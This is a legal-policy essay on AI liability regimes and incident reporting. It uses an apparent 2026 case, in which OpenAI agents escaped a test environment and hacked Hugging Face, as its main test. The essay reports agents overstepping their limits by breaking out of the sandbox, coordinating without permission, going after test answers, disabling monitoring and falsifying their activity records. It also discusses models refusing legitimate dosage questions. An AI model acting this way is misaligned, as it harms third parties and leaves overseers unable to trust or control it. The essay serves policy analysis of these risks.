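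Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If people can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do. If a criminal downloads the weights and uses them in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model he used. A strictly liable developer may therefore pay less in damages if it publishes the weights, even though this is riskier. Under negligence, a jury might find that choice careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it. But this works only if courts are willing to ask whether the model should have been published at all, and Weil expects them to look mainly at narrower precautions.

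### Making ignorance expensive

A court can find a developer negligent for failing to test, but the victim will struggle to prove causation when nobody knows what the test would have found.

Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the rules on causation when those rules would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not try to rescue him. No one could show that a search would probably have saved him, but a federal appeals court still made the defendant pay full damages.

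Another case he cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), is closer to the problem of missing tests. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's highest court made the motel prove that its failure to provide a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have been a witness. Similarly, a safety test might prevent an injury and would leave evidence of what the developer could have done.

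Courts are most lenient about causation when they have strong evidence of breach, so this approach works best when a developer skips a test that careful companies usually run. It does much less to encourage developers to invent tests for dangers nobody has examined.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a suit if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or if it had not hired independent investigators. The directors and officers of such a company could be personally liable after a catastrophe.

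In the logs example, awards of more than 1.5 times the actual harm would make it cheaper for the developer to keep the logs. But if victims could trace only 5 percent of the harm without logs, the award would have to be more than nine times the harm. Extra damages are therefore most practical where victims can often trace the harm even without logs. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such changes would be enough.

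### Records as a defence

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Catastrophic Liability*, they argue that good records reduce a careful developer's liability because they help it prove that it took reasonable care. American courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the AI risk management framework from NIST (the US government's standards agency), as evidence of reasonable practice. NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt the development or use of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. A developer that can show it had and followed such a plan would have a stronger case at trial.

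OpenAI used a defence of this kind in its answer to the Raine family's suit. It said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health, and pointed to a scorecard it had published. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a company's lawyers an argument for better testing, because they can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection in court. They cannot promise the same protection under strict liability.

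Under this defence, a developer that wants a strong record for trial has reason to document every precaution and run the tests it expects to pass, but avoid investigating the most worrying questions. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where researchers found that governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even though companies followed formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues' example of aviation software is more encouraging, but there the documentation is compulsory and regulators audit it, so the example supports Ramakrishnan's case for regulation at least as much as it supports relying on liability.

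### Protection for those who report

Lawmakers can also limit how people use safety information in court. American law bars plaintiffs suing for damages over an air accident from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, but lets them use facts its investigators collected. A similar privilege for AI could protect a developer's own analysis of an incident while leaving its logs available to victims. If it also covered the logs, developers might be more candid, but victims could lose the evidence they need to win.

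American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers in Europe. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a developer worried about fines, but it does not stop a victim from suing over the incident.

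Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models, so it may not cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. The Commission says that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidelines do not bind the courts.

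The duty also may not apply to a model that the developer uses only internally, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

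Victims will not necessarily see the information that the AI Office receives. Kierans and colleagues point out that the Act gives the Office access to developers' internal documents, but a proposed directive to help victims obtain evidence was abandoned in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of that gap. It lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and lets them presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

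### Incident reports in California

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is meant to produce evidence before legislators settle on stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma behind it: acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check.

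Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so a developer can report an incident to the state without disclosing it to the public. The exemption does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy during discovery.

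CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what developers must report. LawAI explains that developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which they may be unable to judge. Many near misses therefore go unreported, although they could reveal a lot about larger dangers.

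Incident reports under SB 53 need only a short description of what happened, and the law does not let the state's emergency office order a technical investigation. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But they choose which assessments to carry out, so a developer that examines its models less thoroughly has less to disclose. Although the law is meant to produce evidence, it therefore still gives developers a reason to avoid finding out about risks. Other developers may not learn much from the incident reports, because the office cannot share the reports with them and publishes only an annual summary.

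LawAI's proposal would require developers to report observable events, such as an agent bypassing its controls, even if no one is hurt. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid the reporting duty by failing to look. They would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they can report critical compliance failures directly to the authorities. An engineer could therefore report a worrying test result that managers wanted to keep quiet. The protections are less useful if the developer avoids testing, because employees then have no results to report.

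Independent testers could help fill that gap. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for outside assessments and a register of AI auditors. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended going further. The proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the testers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. A developer could then no longer avoid creating a record of a danger by choosing not to test for it. The proposals still need the legislature's approval.

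## The 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face as a test of the argument

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents left a test environment that should have had no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The case should suit liability well because OpenAI admitted what had happened and could easily afford to pay, and its agents had left records. The intrusion was also the kind of near miss for which Weil wants courts to award punitive damages.

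### The intrusion and similar incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. METR, an independent research institute, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to the test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets, but that its customers' other data, models and applications were unaffected (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

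OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and published a longer account on 26 August. In the longer account, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It also revealed that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, some of them weeks before the attack (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

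OpenAI's agents had already flooded the RubyGems registry in May, and California alleges that they accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations since April, The Indian Express reports, and one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm that evaluates its models' hacking abilities. Google has made a similar disclosure, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). As these incidents become more common, developers will find it harder to persuade a court that they could not have foreseen them.

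### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Reports conflict over whether Hugging Face asked for compensation. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that developers and researchers could build better defences. A Russian headline, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) ("Hugging Face demanded $100 million from OpenAI after the AI attack incident"), gives the right figure but omits that the request was for computing power, not cash. Delangue also wanted complete records of what the agents had done. In late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, and in early August Delangue would say only that the two companies were having good talks.

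Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face has about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the wish to fight the largest AI developers in court for years. He also thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation. But he called the attack a crime and said existing law should hold companies responsible for such mistakes.

Ordinary damages would have given Hugging Face little reason to sue. Suppose the investigation and repairs cost it $2 million and a lawsuit would cost $3 million. American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, so Hugging Face would be $1 million worse off than if it hadn't sued, even if it recovered the full $2 million. But by staying out of court, it gave up the power to demand the agents' records through discovery.

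### The suits that others brought

Three plaintiffs have used the intrusion in court, none of them an organisation that the agents broke into. Their allegations are unproven.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law against unauthorised computer access. LASST brought the case under another statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under that statute, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It also cites AB 316, a California law that stops a company from arguing in its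 defence that its AI caused the harm on its own.

LASST is asking only for a court order (an injunction) barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The order would leave OpenAI to choose its own precautions, so the judge would not have to decide which ones work or how likely a catastrophe is. But the law already forbids OpenAI to break into other people's computers, so the order would mainly add the threat of punishment for contempt of court.

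The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is harder to use because it requires intent, and no court has decided whose intent counts when an agent acts without instructions. In August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had accessed Amazon customers' accounts. The court reasoned that the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website (Ropes & Gray, 2026). By that reasoning, OpenAI might be the party that accessed Hugging Face, since it was running the agents itself, but that would not prove that OpenAI meant to. LawAI thinks that prosecutors should test the Act anyway and that Congress should extend it to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

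Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the intrusion, over harm that it blamed on ChatGPT. On 28 September Attorney General James Uthmeier cited the intrusion when he asked for a temporary injunction. The orders he wants include a ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). He relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and argues that under it the state need only show that it is likely to win, without proving separately that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm (WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026)).

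Uthmeier is in effect asking a court to create a system of prior approval, which Weil hopes liability can make unnecessary. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The late-October Hindustan Times article *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions no decision on the request.

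California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. He is seeking court orders, civil penalties, the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from it. When IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported on the case, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law or created a public nuisance.

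OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This response may help OpenAI show that its testing was no worse than its competitors', but it does not answer the claim that the company misled people about its own practices.

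According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Not all of the 80-plus incidents were cyberattacks. If the figures are right, a legal investigation revealed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily, and did so before any trial.

The plaintiffs have also relied heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish. LASST quotes OpenAI's account of the test, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents could disable monitoring, and Uthmeier quotes Sam Altman's speech to the United Nations Security Council about risk. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from finding out about risks also applies to sharing what they find.

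### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares, such as the use of a road. If a factory blocks a road, each driver loses a few minutes and has little reason to sue, but the state can ask a court to have the road cleared. This remedy, called abatement, addresses a continuing problem, so the state does not have to add up past losses. That makes the doctrine useful when a direct victim such as Hugging Face does not sue.

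California has to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public and not just the few organisations whose systems the agents entered. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, government bodies and people online more than it benefits society. A judge who accepts this framing has to consider the size of the risk before any large harm has happened, but may not need a precise estimate. OpenAI could run the same tests in a better-isolated environment, so the judge would compare the risk with the cost of the extra isolation. If the isolation is cheap, people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree that OpenAI should pay for it.

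Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law reaches. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the doctrine to opioid marketing and threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson.

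OpenAI's position is weaker than that of a company that sells paint or drugs, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer had misused them. But California is relying mostly on injuries that might happen, while the earlier cases involved widespread injuries that had already occurred.

### What OpenAI would pay under each rule

Bonta asks for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities he names would owe $200,000 each, or $400,000 together. That total would equal the expected harm only if the 80 incidents had together created a one in 2.5 million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

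The court will decide at trial how to count violations, and the total could be much larger. Counting each of the 700 agents separately would bring it to $1.75 million per defendant for the Hugging Face attack alone. Penalties for misleading statements can add up faster, because a court may count each time a company made one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. But a total counted this way depends on how often OpenAI made the statements, and has little to do with how dangerous its agents were. The court orders could also cost OpenAI more than the penalties, for example if they delayed a new model by several months.

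The table compares these penalties with what OpenAI would owe under the rules in earlier sections. It assumes that Hugging Face lost $2 million, and that a jury found either a 0.002 percent or a 0.2 percent chance that the testing would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. Punitive damages follow the simpler reading of Weil's formula, which uses actual harm.

| Basis for payment | If Hugging Face sues and wins | If it does not sue |
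|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2 million | $0 |
| Strict liability | $2 million | $0 |
| Compensation plus Weil's punitive damages, at 0.002% | $22 million | $0 |
| Compensation plus Weil's punitive damages, at 0.2% | $2.002 billion | $0 |
| California's penalties, with 80 violations and two defendants | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Hugging Face would have had fairly good evidence for a negligence claim. OpenAI's models had broken out of test environments before, and engineers know how to keep a test off the internet. Some security researchers blamed the break-in on a misconfigured environment, which would make carelessness easier to prove. OpenAI could answer that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw, or that Hugging Face's losses were purely financial and so fell outside its duty of care. But uncertainty about precautions would matter less here than in a case where the victim had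 to explain how OpenAI should have trained its agents not to try to break out.

Strict liability would matter more if OpenAI had isolated the test properly and the agents had still escaped. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. He was describing carelessness, but a tiger's owner is legally liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. A court that treated the agents like tigers could therefore hold OpenAI liable without examining its test environment. The court would first have to accept that testing the agents carried a high risk of physical harm, and nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face.

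Under either negligence or strict liability, OpenAI would owe $2 million, whether the agents had come close to causing a catastrophe or had never been capable of one. Only Weil's punitive damages would reflect the difference. Under present law, Hugging Face would have to show malice or recklessness to get them, and a jury might find that ignoring repeated escapes was reckless. With punitive damages limited to nine times the compensation, the award would be at most $18 million. That is close to the $20 million justified by the lower estimate of risk, but less than 1 percent of the $2 billion justified by the higher estimate.

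The incident partly supports Weil's suggestion that systems with narrow tasks might be caught before more dangerous ones. The goal of OpenAI's agents was only to do well on a test, and Hugging Face did detect them. But LawAI notes that some agents had falsified the records of their own activity. Systems with modest goals may therefore also hide what they do, and more capable systems may hide it better.

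Larger awards would probably have changed Hugging Face's decision. With even a 10 percent chance of winning $2 billion, a lawsuit that cost $3 million would have an expected return of $200 million, and law firms would compete to pay for it. So Hugging Face's decision not to sue is weak evidence against Weil's full proposal. It is much stronger evidence against relying on compensatory damages alone, because Hugging Face didn't seek them even though the attack was widely publicised and OpenAI was wealthy and had admitted what its agents did.

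### Whether expected liability reached the developers

Weil's argument depends on developers acting on the liability they expect, even before courts have settled the law. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. The people who decide what Anthropic tells its investors were therefore already considering liability, although no court had yet held a developer responsible for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

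The warning is weaker evidence that Anthropic became more careful. Companies that sell shares have good reason to list every serious risk they can think of, because investors may sue over any they omit. Uncertainty about the law also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a developer that sees only an even chance of a court holding it liable will treat a possible $2 billion award as if it were $1 billion.

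It is unclear whether liability caused OpenAI's pause in training, which makes the pause weaker evidence. The company announced it on 25 September, three days before Uthmeier's request and four days before LASST sued, so it was not responding to either. It may have expected more lawsuits, since Florida's original case was under way and a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded answers about the intrusion. But OpenAI also faced a congressional investigation and bad publicity, and its own tests had shown that it could not reliably contain its agents. Any of these could have led it to pause training even without the threat of damages.

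## The objection that liability holds back innovation

OpenAI's pause in training, whatever caused it, also delayed any good its next models would have done. Critics think liability would likewise hold back useful AI of every kind. They argue that developers collect only part of the benefit of AI, that courts apply unclear standards, that legal costs burden small companies most, and that foreign rivals can avoid liability.

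### Benefits that developers do not capture

Suppose an AI system would earn its developer $30 million, give other people $40 million in benefits, and cause $50 million in expected harm even after all reasonable precautions. Releasing it would make society $20 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $20 million, so it wouldn't release the system.

Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful reason to prefer negligence. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its system does, but the developer can't collect all the benefits. He thinks the problem is worse for foundation models, which underlie today's leading AI systems, because they have as many uses as computers or the internet. A developer that faces only negligence claims owes nothing for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, so it releases the system.

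It might also release a system that society would be better off without. The table adds a second system that has the same benefits but causes $90 million in expected harm.

| | Harm of $50 million | Harm of $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of release on society | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $20 million |
| Strict liability | Developer holds it back | Developer holds it back |
| Negligence, if courts check only the usual precautions | Developer releases it | Developer releases it |
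| Negligence, if courts weigh all benefits against all harm | Developer releases it | Developer holds it back |

Ramakrishnan wants developers to be liable only when their decisions were unjustified. A court that weighs all of a system's benefits against all of its harm would decide correctly for both the useful system and the harmful one. But the court would have to estimate the size of the risk as well as the benefits, which may be just as hard to estimate for a general-purpose system. If Weil is right that courts will ask only whether developers took the usual precautions, negligence law protects the developer of the harmful system as well as the developer of the useful one.

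If the $40 million goes to the developer's customers, the developer may be able to recover the $20 million it needs by raising its price. But it cannot charge strangers, such as patients who benefit years later from a discovery that the system helped to make.

An English judge gave the traditional answer to this objection in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam engine set fire to a haystack. He said that if the profit from a dangerous machine can't pay for the damage it causes, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that real markets don't always work this way, and that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

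He thinks liability may matter even more for how a model behaves than for whether a company releases it. One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose refusing these questions would cost the developer $2 million in revenue, prevent $10 million of harm, and deprive users of $25 million in benefits they weren't paying for. A strictly liable developer would refuse because doing so saves it $8 million, even though society as a whole loses $17 million.

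Ramakrishnan accepts that a negligence rule would only reduce this problem, since companies also worry about legal costs and mistaken verdicts. He suggests that judges dismiss many claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty. Courts have done this for car dealers, who do not have to check whether their customers have driving licences.

### Subsidies and cheap precautions

Weil replies that governments should pay for the outside benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. An accurate payment would lead the developer to release the useful system in the table but not the harmful one. If the government paid $40 million on release, the developer would gain $20 million from the useful system and still lose $20 million on the harmful one. Weil describes a liability exemption as a badly targeted subsidy. In the example, an exemption would be worth $50 million to the developer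 for the useful system and $90 million for the harmful one, although both provide the same benefits.

The reply assumes that a government can estimate the benefits. If officials estimate them at $15 million, the developer does not release the useful system, and if they estimate them at $65 million, the developer releases the harmful one. Weil argues for liability partly on the ground that officials cannot judge the risk of a particular system in advance, and they may be no better at judging its benefits.

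The payment must also depend on what the model does. A general research grant would not persuade the developer to let the model answer questions about doses, because the developer would receive the grant either way. Shavell agrees with Weil that strict liability combined with subsidies is the right response in principle. Ramakrishnan answers that only a very finely targeted subsidy would work, and doubts that a legislature would pass one or that an agency could run it.

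Weil also argues that liability mostly pushes developers towards measures that reduce risk without greatly reducing benefits. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would prevent $35 million of the useful system's $50 million in harm. The strictly liable developer buys the safeguard, releases the system and makes $10 million. Society gains $50 million, compared with $20 million if the system were released without the safeguard.

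That result requires a very effective safeguard. One that costs $5 million has to prevent more than half of the harm before the developer will release the system. If it prevents only $20 million of harm, the developer would lose $5 million by releasing the system, so it holds the system back, and society loses $35 million. The developer also has to know that the safeguard works. Some cheap precautions, such as refusing to discuss doses, do sacrifice benefits the developer cannot charge for.

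In his answer to Frazier, Weil adds that if AI is as valuable as they both expect, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even if they pay for all the harm it causes. This argument is persuasive for the industry as a whole, but less so for valuable uses that earn little, such as diagnosing rare diseases in poor countries.

### Unclear standards and lay juries

In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Frazier objects to legal phrases such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk". He says there is no consensus on what they require, who should set the standard, or which of the companies involved in building a system should have to meet it. He also fears that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they don't intend.

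The policy writer Dean Ball attacks liability more broadly in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He opens with Dewayne Johnson, a California school groundskeeper who was soaked with the weedkiller Roundup when a hose broke and later developed cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer, but a San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which was reduced to $21 million on appeal. Ball asks why juries so often find dangers in products that specialist regulators consider safe. He calls the system a casino, in which a few plaintiffs win large sums and most get nothing.

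The Roundup jury had to choose between experts who disagreed, as juries in AI cases often would. Ball says the World Health Organization took the same view of Roundup as the American regulator, but the organisation's own cancer research agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

An unclear standard can deter even a careful company. Suppose a developer takes every precaution worth taking, and its system will earn $4 million but is still expected to cause $20 million of harm. If there is a 25 percent chance that juries will wrongly call the developer careless, it expects to pay $5 million in damages and abandons the system. It might instead spend $1 million on extra documentation that makes no one safer but reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to 5 percent. It would then expect to pay $1 million in damages and would go ahead, expecting a profit of $2 million. Frazier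 calls this sort of spending "accountability theatre".

Under strict liability, the same developer would owe the whole $20 million. Mistaken verdicts make negligence more like strict liability, but still cheaper for the developer. Such verdicts are a problem for anyone who wants negligence to protect systems with large outside benefits. They are less of a problem for Weil, because strict liability does not depend on a verdict about care. But strict liability would not have prevented the dispute in the Roundup case, which was about what caused the cancer.

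Ball nevertheless prefers negligence to strict liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he argues that American software has flourished partly because its makers are hard to sue, and that AI may end this protection. He thinks a fight to preserve it would fail, so he looks for alternatives. In one, AI systems would negotiate a contract between the developer and each business customer that sets out who pays for which harms. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. In return, the developer could not be sued in tort.

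A contract would give both companies more certainty, but the four hundred strangers in the identity theft example would not be parties to it. Ball says that contracts could provide for injured outsiders and that legislators could set minimum terms. But the companies would have no reason to offer outsiders generous terms unless the law required it. Ball also accepts that contracts would not deal with catastrophes, though he doubts that liability alone does much to prevent them either.

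Other scholars think courts can provide enough certainty themselves. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that tort law adjusted to the internet without being replaced, and that judges and juries can take a new industry's needs into account. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts assess an AI system's documented characteristics, including its safety design. A company acting in good faith would then know in advance how a court would judge it. The proposal would help most with known safety practices, because nobody can write a useful benchmark for a precaution that may not work.

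American courts have so far had few chances to decide how to handle injuries caused by AI. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examined federal court opinions about AI and found that most disputes were between companies, typically over intellectual property and consumer protection. Judges often ended cases on procedural grounds before the parties could argue about the harm. The study does not cover state courts, where families have brought several of the suits against OpenAI over suicides.

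### Large companies and small ones

Frazier expects unclear and varied state laws to favour large companies. A big developer already has a compliance department, while a small one may not be able to afford the lawyers it needs to follow the rules of dozens of states. If these lawyers cost $2 million a year, they would take a fifth of a start-up's $10 million revenue, but only 0.004 percent of a large company's $50 billion.

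Weil answers that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. He also says strict liability avoids the problem entirely, because it doesn't require companies to take any particular action, so they face no conflicting requirements. That goes slightly too far, because states could still disagree about which harms strict liability covers and how much a victim can recover, and a company would need lawyers to work out what it might owe. But it could sell the same model everywhere, which it might not be able to do if states required different safeguards.

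Small companies have less to lose than large ones if a court orders them to pay for a large accident. Weil's compulsory insurance would remove this advantage. It would make small companies safer, but it would also strengthen Frazier's complaint about costs.

Companies may respond to liability by growing. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied what companies did after scientists identified new carcinogens to which their workers had been exposed. The companies at risk of liability, especially financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash. An AI start-up could rarely afford to do that, but liability might give it more reason to sell itself to a company that could absorb a large loss.

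Small companies can also end up paying for liability that the law places on someone else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides general-purpose AI to other businesses. Making the provider liable gives everyone more reason to invest in safety but reduces the profits that would pay for the investment, and either effect can be larger. In one case, neither safety nor profits change, because the provider charges its customers higher fees.

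### Foreign rivals

Frazier also worries that the United States would lose its lead in AI under a patchwork of state laws. How much liability would erode that lead depends on which companies have to pay. Courts usually apply the law of the place where an injury happens, so an American company and a Chinese one selling to the same hospital in Ohio would generally face the same rules. Both would generally face Brazilian law for injuries in Brazil. American liability therefore does not automatically put American companies at a disadvantage abroad.

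The disadvantage to American developers is greater when victims cannot collect from the foreign company. A Chinese developer might publish its model's weights and own nothing in the United States. American businesses could then use the model without paying for the cost of injuries, which an American developer would have to include in its price. But if the model injured someone, the business that used it might be the only defendant the victim could collect from, which gives the business some reason to pay more for a model from a developer that can share the damages.

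Weil admits that tort law cannot solve this problem on its own. He suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. An agency enforcing domestic safety rules would find it just as hard to control a model that anyone can download.

### What happened to other products

In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation" and recommended overhauling it. Economists who have tried to measure the effect have found a more complicated pattern.

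W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers across many industries, using data from the mid-1980s. At average liability costs, liability increased research and development spending relative to sales by 15 percent. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. Liability raises the cost of a new product, but it also makes a safer product more valuable to its maker. The study compared different companies at about the same time, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

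Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied American states that reduced doctors' liability between 1985 and 2005 by capping the damages patients could win for losses such as pain and suffering. In a 2016 draft, they estimated that the caps reduced patents for medical instruments by about 14 percent. They attribute this to lower demand for devices that make treatment safer, which doctors buy when they fear lawsuits. The effect was strongest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue most often. The number of patents of the highest and lowest quality, measured by how often later patents cited them, did not change significantly.

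The caps protected the people who used the devices, not the companies that made them, so the closest comparison for AI is the liability of deployers. A hospital that must pay for its AI agent's mistakes has a reason to buy a safer agent, which gives developers a reason to build one.

The best evidence that liability can do serious damage comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large chemical companies earned little from implants, so many stopped supplying makers of any kind of implant.

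*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in implants then fell sharply. The 2019 draft compares American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the products that had failed. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices, and the decline affected companies of all sizes. Patents by American companies also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This supports the worry about foreign rivals, at least where liability cuts off a supply that those rivals can still get.

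DuPont's own innovation in polymers did not noticeably suffer, so a study of only the company that was sued would have missed most of the damage. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later.

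Galasso and Luo's next study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), covers lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves, in this case leading makers of medical devices. According to the 2024 draft, which covers 45 companies from 1995 to 2020, a company was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new product in a category while fighting a major lawsuit there. Competitors in the same category also slowed down, but by less. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Patenting did not slow, and devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

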